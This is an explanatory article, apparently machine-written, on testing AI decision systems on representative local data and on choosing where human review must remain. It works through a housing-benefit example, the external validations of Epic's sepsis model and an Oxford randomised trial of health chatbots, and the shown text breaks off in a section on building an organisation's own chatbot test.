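# Testing AI on representative data and deciding where human review must remain

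## What testing on real cases and human review mean

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. Some systems only make recommendations to an official or a doctor, while others decide alone. An organisation considering buying one must find out how often the system would be wrong on the organisation's own cases, and choose which decisions a person must still examine. These tasks are connected because a test shows how many errors reviewers would have to find and correct.

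Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit a year, and caseworkers read every one. The agency wants an AI system to separate the claims it can pay at once from those it should investigate as possibly unsound, meaning that the applicant does not qualify or has claimed too much. A vendor offers a system that it advertises as 95% accurate.

### Measuring the errors

Before relying on that figure, the agency needs to run its own test. *Representative test data* are test cases whose people, inputs, conditions and outcomes match those in actual use. Here the agency might pick 1,000 claims at random from last year's 10,000, including those with blank fields, photographed payslips and letters in other languages. A thousand neatly typed forms from head office would be easier to collect, but they would probably make the system look better than it is.

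The agency also needs a *reference standard*, the answer that testers treat as correct when they score an output. Last year's decisions are a poor choice because they include caseworkers' mistakes, and a system that repeated those mistakes would score well. It would be better to have two senior caseworkers investigate each of the 1,000 claims without seeing the system's output, and a third settle their disagreements. If they find 10 unsound claims, the *base rate* (the share of all cases that have the feature being looked for) is 1%, and the agency can expect about 100 unsound claims in a year.

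Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. At a base rate of 1%, two systems with the same accuracy can differ enormously, and a rule that flags nobody beats both:

| 10,000 claims, 100 of them unsound | System A | System B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound claims flagged (of 100) | 95 | 20 | 0 |
| Sound claims flagged (of 9,900) | 495 | 420 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 99% |
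| Sensitivity | 95% | 20% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 4.5% | none |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, which for System A is 95 of 100 unsound claims. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag, which for System A is 9,405 of 9,900 sound claims. *Positive predictive value* is the share of the system's flags that are right. For System A this is 95 of 590, so about five in six of the people it flags have made a sound claim.

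Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the system:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If one claim in ten were unsound, System A would have a positive predictive value of 68%. On a test set in which half the claims were unsound, the figure would be 95%, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it. Many systems give each case a score, and the agency can choose the score at which a claim is flagged. A lower threshold will catch more unsound claims but also stop more sound ones.

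All these figures are estimates, because another random 1,000 claims would give somewhat different results. A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that fits a test's result. The usual level is 95%, which means that if the agency repeated the test many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Suppose the system gets 950 of the 1,000 test claims right. Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives a fairly narrow interval for its accuracy, from about 93.5% to 96.2%. The interval for its sensitivity is much wider because the test contains only 10 unsound claims. If the system catches 9 of them, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

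With 100 unsound claims, 95 of them caught, the interval would narrow to between 89% and 98%. To find that many by random sampling, the agency would have to investigate a whole year's claims. It could instead add unsound claims from earlier years, but the test set would then no longer have the real base rate, and the agency would have to calculate the positive predictive value from the formula. The added claims may also be easier to catch than other unsound claims, since somebody already caught them.

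Choosing between two products takes more test tasks than many buyers expect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write software, estimates that with 100 test tasks for each of two products, a buyer can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 17 percentage points or more. It advises organisations to state the smallest detectable gap before they start testing.

### Why a vendor's figure or a benchmark score is not enough

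A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule and, usually, a public ranking. Its score is an average over the test cases. The agency wants to know the average over all the claims the system will handle, which nobody can observe in advance. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify inferring the second average from the first. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out, for example, cases the developer trained it on. They must be drawn independently from the single population the tester wants to draw a conclusion about, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, though the tester may then need a larger sample.

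A vendor can report an honest figure from a population that differs from the agency's. Its test claims may come from another country, with different forms, different rules and a base rate of 20%. Independence is also often a problem for public benchmarks, because developers train large models on internet text that may include the benchmark tasks. For that reason, *Coding Agents Have Converged* favours tasks from an organisation's private files. It also found that the ranking of the software built around a model can reverse when the model changes, so a buyer should test the exact combination of model and software it plans to use.

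*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) frames the difficulty more generally, as whether the recorded evidence settles what to do. The evidence is sufficient if every possibility consistent with it calls for the same action. If different possibilities call for different actions, further calculation on the same evidence won't help, and somebody has to collect more. For example, two housing systems could have identical public scores but call for different actions because only one can read photographed payslips. In a controlled experiment in the paper, prediction ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a response that mattered in use and that the benchmark left out. The size of that drop can't be used to forecast results at a benefits agency, but it shows how little a good score can guarantee about something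 nobody measured.

Public scores can still help the agency decide which products to try, but it then needs to test them on its own cases, more than once. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a paper on preparing transport data, recommends that teams write tasks from their own work, include representative local data, and rerun the test whenever the model or its settings change. The paper treats the result as one input to the deployment decision, alongside validation and monitoring.

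### Forms of human involvement

System A would make 500 errors a year even if the agency's test had measured it perfectly. A person could step in at several points in the process to deal with these errors. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these forms of human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under the strictest arrangement, no decision is made without a caseworker's approval. Baum and Laux call the caseworker a "gate" and reserve the common phrase "human in the loop" for this role. The agency's 10,000 claims, spread over 250 working days, come to 40 a day. One caseworker working an eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each claim.

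A supervisor could instead watch the decisions as they come out and step in where something looks wrong. Each decision goes ahead unless he intervenes, which makes him a "switch", or a human on the loop. His ability to intervene depends on how much time he has and what his employer allows. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the power to halt the entire system without risk of reprisal.

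Checking a sample of decisions afterwards takes less work. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. By then the decisions have taken effect, so the reviewer mainly corrects the system's future behaviour. Sampling is also better at finding frequent errors than rare ones. A random 10% of System A's decisions would contain about 50 wrong flags and, on average, 0.5 missed claims. The agency would soon learn that it was stopping too many sound claims, but it might go years without noticing what kind of unsound claim it was paying.

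Appeals rely on applicants to find errors. Hardly anyone appeals a payment that is too high, and people whom the agency wrongly refused may not know they can object. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that people often did not check. If they did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved at any stage.

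A *solely automated decision* is one in which no person plays a real part. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that a person must assess the particular decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A caseworker who approves each claim meets that test if he really considers the claim. Spot checks fail it because some decisions go unchecked. Review only when a customer objects also fails, as in the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm. By the same reasoning, when a supervisor watches the system, human involvement is meaningful only in the decisions he examines before they take effect.

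Safeguards such as sampling and appeals can therefore be useful even though the decision remains solely automated. Conversely, a process may require a caseworker to approve each decision, but if she clicks "approve" 40 times a day without reading, Baum and Laux deny that she provides oversight. They think a well-prepared supervisor outside the process may protect people better. *Meaningful review* requires someone who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

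### Three reasons for human review

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes lawmakers may have for requiring a person in the process. Some have little to do with better decisions. A hearing before a person may respect an applicant's dignity even if the outcome is the same, and a named official gives the public somebody to hold responsible. Three other reasons often given in debates about AI are that the system is inaccurate, that it is biased, or that nobody can see why it decides as it does. Each supports review only if a reviewer would do better. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively "an uninterrogated assumption", and *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the same complaint.

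The argument from inaccuracy is that people should check the system because it makes mistakes. Michigan's experience seems to support this. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that MIDAS was wrong in 93% of cases, while 44% of fraud allegations were wrong when a person had reviewed them. The positive predictive value was therefore 7% without review and 56% with it. But this was an audit, not an experiment, so the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and even with a reviewer nearly half the accusations were false.

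A reviewer can also add errors. Suppose the housing agency's caseworkers review System A's 590 flags and clear four in five of the wrong ones, but also one in five of the right ones. They spare 396 people an investigation but let 19 more unsound claims through, which cuts sensitivity from 95% to 76%. Most people would probably accept that exchange in housing benefit, but they might not in cancer screening. An alternative to review is to keep a bad system out of use. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have dealt with the risks.

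In a test, bias means that errors fall more heavily on one group. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's applicants were born abroad, and their claims are unsound no more often than anyone else's. System A could wrongly flag 198 (10%) of their 1,980 sound claims and 297 (3.75%) of the other applicants' 7,920. Its overall specificity would still be 95%. A *subgroup analysis*, which measures errors separately for each group, would reveal the difference. A caseworker who reads one file at a time probably would not notice it, and she may share the bias. So the argument from bias for human review holds only if reviewers notice the pattern and correct it. Experiments with recruiters have tested whether they do.

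The argument from opacity is that an applicant may be unable to learn why the agency refused her claim, because the vendor keeps the system's reasons secret or the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Human minds are opaque too, but Crootof and colleagues point out that societies have ways of questioning human decision-makers and finding faults in their reasoning. That helps the applicant only if the reviewer forms his own judgement from the file. If he sees a flag, agrees with it and writes a justification afterwards, she receives his guess at the system's reasons. An explanation from the system does not always help either. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

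## A hospital sepsis alarm tested outside its developer's data

Hundreds of American hospitals have faced the same problem as the housing agency, in their case with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chances of survival, but the first signs are vague, and doctors often cannot tell which patients with an infection will need intensive care.

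Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US hospitals, offered those hospitals the Epic Sepsis Model. The model gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. When a score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. A clinician must order any treatment, so she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the alarm helps only if she learns something new from it.

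Epic built the first version from the records of three health systems, using a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a risk. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures as the kinds of input.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at every possible threshold. The area therefore does not depend on the hospital's threshold or on how common sepsis is, and a hospital cannot work out from it how many of its alerts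 will be right.

By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. University of Michigan researchers then published what they described as the first independent validation.

### The Michigan test of 2021

An *external validation* tests a model on data from a place or organisation not involved in building it. Michigan's hospital was not among Epic's three data sources. The researchers, who published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if the record met either a federal surveillance definition or a combination of diagnosis codes and physical signs. They used the hospital's own alert threshold of 6, which was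 within Epic's recommended range.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The area under the curve was 0.63. As Fierce Healthcare reported, the model issued alerts in 18% of all stays but had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

| 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 caught | 159 wrongly flagged | 181 |
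| No alert | 44 missed | 775 correctly left alone | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, the alarm issued 181 alerts and caught 22 patients with sepsis, about 17 of whom had received timely antibiotics anyway. The alarm might have sped up treatment for the other 5.

Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that customers should tune the model before using it. But a higher threshold would have lowered sensitivity below 33% and left the area under the curve unchanged.

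### Why the model did worse than its developer reported

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it is now used on. The mix of patients, the base rate, or the way staff record the same facts may differ. The relation between an input and the outcome can also change. For example, if staff at one hospital order a blood test only for patients they are worried about, while staff at another order it for everyone, the order is a warning sign at the first hospital but nearly meaningless at the second.

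Differences in patients seem to have affected the performance of Epic's model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. A likely reason is that the records of very ill patients look similar whether or not the patients have sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

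Recording habits are harder to see from outside, because two hospitals can treat the same patient alike and still produce different data. A blank oxygen field may mean that the patient is breathing ordinary air or that a nurse has not filled in the form. Laboratories also return results at different speeds. A later version of Epic's model gives unreliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine test. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and before a count was available, compared with fewer than 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

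A third source of the gap was the reference standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in essence trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The two sides had measured different things. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered what it measured less useful to a hospital.

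The definition of sepsis can substantially change a model's measured performance, even with the same model and patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the revised model against three standard definitions at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. The area under the curve was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the federal surveillance definition. Depending on the definition, the same 198,494 hospital visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases.

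Sepsis-3, a respected definition of sepsis, may place the start of the condition too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore raise an alarm several hours before a patient meets the definition, but still after a good doctor would have started treatment.

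### Inputs that leak the answer

The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect a serious infection, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the problem. Researchers call this *leakage*, which means that an input carries information about the answer that would not be available when the prediction is needed. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives a similar example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

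To find out how much the leak mattered, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to Michigan's records with 77,582 stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (a measure of how badly the body is coping). Any of these suggested that clinicians already had sepsis in mind. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

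| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the base rate, so a nurse who picked patients at random would have found sepsis about as often.

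Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because less information about a patient is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, excluding any input that reflected doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if Epic's model had been relying on doctors' suspicions.

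This also matters for human review. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees the alarm go off may take it for a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own judgment.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits to patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues discuss one before-and-after study that offers some evidence of a benefit. The odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model came into use. But the study identified sepsis patients by their billing codes. If a new alert makes staff diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if nobody receives better treatment.

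### The revised model

The 2021 figures are for the original version of Epic's product. In 2022 Epic released version 2, which combines many small decision trees and which a hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, though more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

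| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold needed | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Version 2 beat the original at every site. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so most of the leak appears to be gone. Results before treatment also generally held up at Mass General Brigham, but for Sepsis-3 the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

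The differences between hospitals are a good reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At all four sites, at least 74% of the patients flagged did not go on to develop sepsis.

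The study can show that the model often detects sepsis before doctors do, but not how often it detects sepsis that they miss altogether. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having sepsis, and an alert for him would count as a false alarm.

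An alarm's measured accuracy also depends on how testers count its scores. Most studies give each stay a single score, usually the highest one before sepsis began. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this for 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston and found an area under the curve of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. With this method, the area was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

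The second count is closer to a nurse's experience, since she has to respond to alerts as they arrive and cannot wait to see which was the highest. But Tufts had not retrained the model, which may account for part of the poor result. Mass General Brigham had retrained it, and a similar count there with an eight-hour window gave 0.84.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce alerts. At Tufts, simulated muting for eight hours cut the area under the curve to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its test.

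### How a hospital can run its own test

The hospital should first decide which patients it would use the alarm for, and at what point in their care. Dutta and colleagues included everyone who came to an emergency department, and 68% of those visits ended without admission. The area under the curve for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, probably because patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are easy to score as low risk. A hospital that wants an alarm for its wards needs to know how it performs on ward patients.

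The next step is to test the alarm on every eligible stay from a recent period, including stays with missing results. This period must not overlap with the training period. Mass General Brigham trained its version on patients from early 2023, tested it on patients from March to August 2024, and calculated the minimum sample size beforehand. Measuring rare harms requires much larger samples. The hospital should also count errors separately for groups such as older patients.

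Before anyone looks at the results, the hospital should write down what counts as sepsis, when it begins, and what score triggers an alert. A computer can apply the definition to thousands of records, but somebody should check a sample by hand, as researchers at Mass General Brigham did with 35 records. If staff try 50 thresholds and report the best, its result will be partly luck, so they can choose a threshold on one batch of stays and test it on the next. The right threshold depends on how many patients they have time to check. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits.

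The hospital can then begin *silent testing*, in which the software scores live cases and stores the results without showing them to anyone who makes decisions about care. This is safer than switching the alarm on to test it, and gives cleaner data. Clinicians who see alerts may order more cultures and antibiotics, and since those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alarm can help create the cases it appears to predict. An alert may also lead to treatment so early that the patient never meets the criteria, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

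The hospital can use the silent results to compare the alarm with current practice. For each sepsis patient, staff note the time of the first alert and the time of a clinician's first relevant order. The most important cases are those in which the alert came first, by long enough to make a difference. Dividing the total number of alerts by the number of these cases gives the number of alerts the alarm produces for each one. A good silent result still doesn't prove that patients will do better, because clinicians may ignore the alerts or have nothing more to offer. To find out, the hospital would need to introduce the alarm in some wards first and compare patient outcomes there with those elsewhere.

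Test results also go out of date. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alarm in April 2020. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker, but staff still had more alerts to handle during an emergency.

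A sudden change in the number of alerts is therefore a useful warning, and a hospital can count alerts every day without knowing who really had sepsis. Accuracy takes longer to measure because it depends on the diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues calculated it weekly and found no decline over their study period. A hospital should repeat the full test when the vendor updates the model, when its laboratory or record system changes, or before using the alarm in a new ward.

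### Whether small hospitals can afford it

According to an editorial published with the 2021 study, health systems must employ people who can evaluate such models, which is hard for a rural hospital to do. Few hospitals of any size have published results from testing these models. TechTarget reported that researchers at Northwell Health searched for outside validations of Epic's predictive tools up to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering 34 sites.

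Cost may be less of an obstacle to testing than it appears. The record system already calculates and stores the scores. For the 2024 study, the researchers "only had to pull the data and perform their analysis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Untested alarms also cost money. If checking a patient takes ten minutes, 181 alerts per 1,000 stays take about 30 hours of staff time, most of it spent on people without sepsis.

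A shortage of cases is the more serious problem. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. In five and a half months, the two hospitals had 11,215 visits but only 102 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition and 19 under the Medicare definition. One such hospital might need a year or more to collect 100 cases.

Small hospitals could pool their results. The four health systems in the 2026 study each ran the same analysis on their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any of them. A regional association or the vendor could supply the analysis program to small hospitals. But a pooled average won't show how well the alarm performs in any one hospital, given how much the four systems differed.

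A small local check can fill part of that gap. Suppose a small hospital runs the alarm silently until it has flagged 100 patients, and a doctor then reads their records. If 12 of them had sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from about 7% to 20%. That range is too wide to choose between two similar products, but narrow enough to reject a claim that half the alerts will be right. The doctor would also need to read some records of patients who weren't flagged, to look for cases the alarm missed. If this is too much work, the hospital can leave the alarm off until someone has tested it on patients like its own.

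## Health chatbots tested alone and with real users

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which takes its inputs from hospital records and alerts trained staff, a health chatbot depends on what a worried person chooses to type, and that same person must then judge the reply. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer almost any message. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot advice for patients, cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. A chatbot can therefore influence whether someone seeks care at all, with no professional involved.

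### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. Each participant read about an everyday health problem, written as though it were happening to them. They then said which service they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

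To set the reference standard, three doctors revised ten scenarios until they all agreed on the best service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. The marking was generous because a participant needed to name only one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also tested each model without participants, giving it the full text of each scenario and the same two questions 60 times.

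| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

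The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. About 43% of all participants' service choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. GPT-4o's users were nonetheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

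A health service choosing among these models by their scores when tested without users would have picked Llama 3 for recognising conditions and rejected Command R+. In conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, though the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the conversations failed

Much of the loss happened because participants didn't give the chatbot the information it needed. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

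Doctors learn to ask for such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient experiences and a case written out ready for assessment. In many of the Oxford conversations, neither the participant nor the chatbot closed that gap.

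Two GPT-4o users worked from the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the first user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the other user how quickly the headache came on, and would probably have worried about the stiff neck anyway.

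Some mistakes clearly came from the models. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, it gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details.

More of the loss came at the end, when participants had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than a random pick from the suggestions. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The participants were in effect the chatbot's human reviewers, with the authority to reject its advice but without the competence to review it meaningfully.

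The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient knows where it hurts and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, and rare ones might give different results.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

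Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a public benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But in several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did.

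Exam writers select the relevant facts and put them in medical language, which a real patient would have to do alone. Exam questions also don't test whether a frightened reader would understand the answer. Even without the training data contamination discussed earlier, a high score would show only that the model can solve a well-described case.

The test format can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), newer models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages worded as a patient might write them than on the same kind of task in exam format. In one asthma case, models always gave the right advice when they could answer freely, but did so at most 24% of the time when they had to choose a lettered option.

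Another common method replaces the human user with a second language model. The Oxford team had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

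The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did, while real people's answers varied. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only 2 or 3 points higher in choosing a service. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulation costs little and may reveal obvious faults before people take part, but these results give no reason to accept it as a substitute for testing with real users.

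### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The trial used models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. More medical knowledge alone would have helped the old models little with naming conditions, since they already did this 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. Asking better questions and giving clearer advice could bring larger gains. According to *CARE-Bench*, the best reply to a vague complaint may be a question and a brief safety warning. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the case is an emergency, but self-care may be enough if they only skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

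TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a 2026 test of OpenAI's health product. In one asthma scenario, the product identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Its advice also tended to be less urgent when users, or friends or relatives they mentioned, played down the symptoms. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect typical use, because the product is designed for follow-up questions that supply more context.

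OpenAI's objection is reasonable, and the asthma result with free answers gives it some support. But that result came from a study without human participants, so it cannot show what real users would have typed or done. One of the Oxford researchers, writing for Gavi in *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, thinks studies of newer versions suggest that the same problems remain. Studies in clinics have also begun, including *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), but a feasibility study is not designed to compare people who use a system with people who do not.

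It is therefore unclear whether the gap has narrowed. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the Oxford design with a current product, members of the public and a control group. Participants in the original trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, so paying participants is a small part of the cost of such a test.

### Building a test from an organisation's own requests

The same problems arise in other services. If the housing agency wants a chatbot to tell applicants which documents they need and when to send them, it has to build its own test, because public benchmarks contain few questions about the agency's rules.

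As with its claims, the agency can start with a random sample of last year's messages, including those that are misspelled or don't clearly ask a question. Staff should not edit them. If the agency also wants enough messages from a small group, such as applicants with disabilities, it can sample extra ones and report their results separately.

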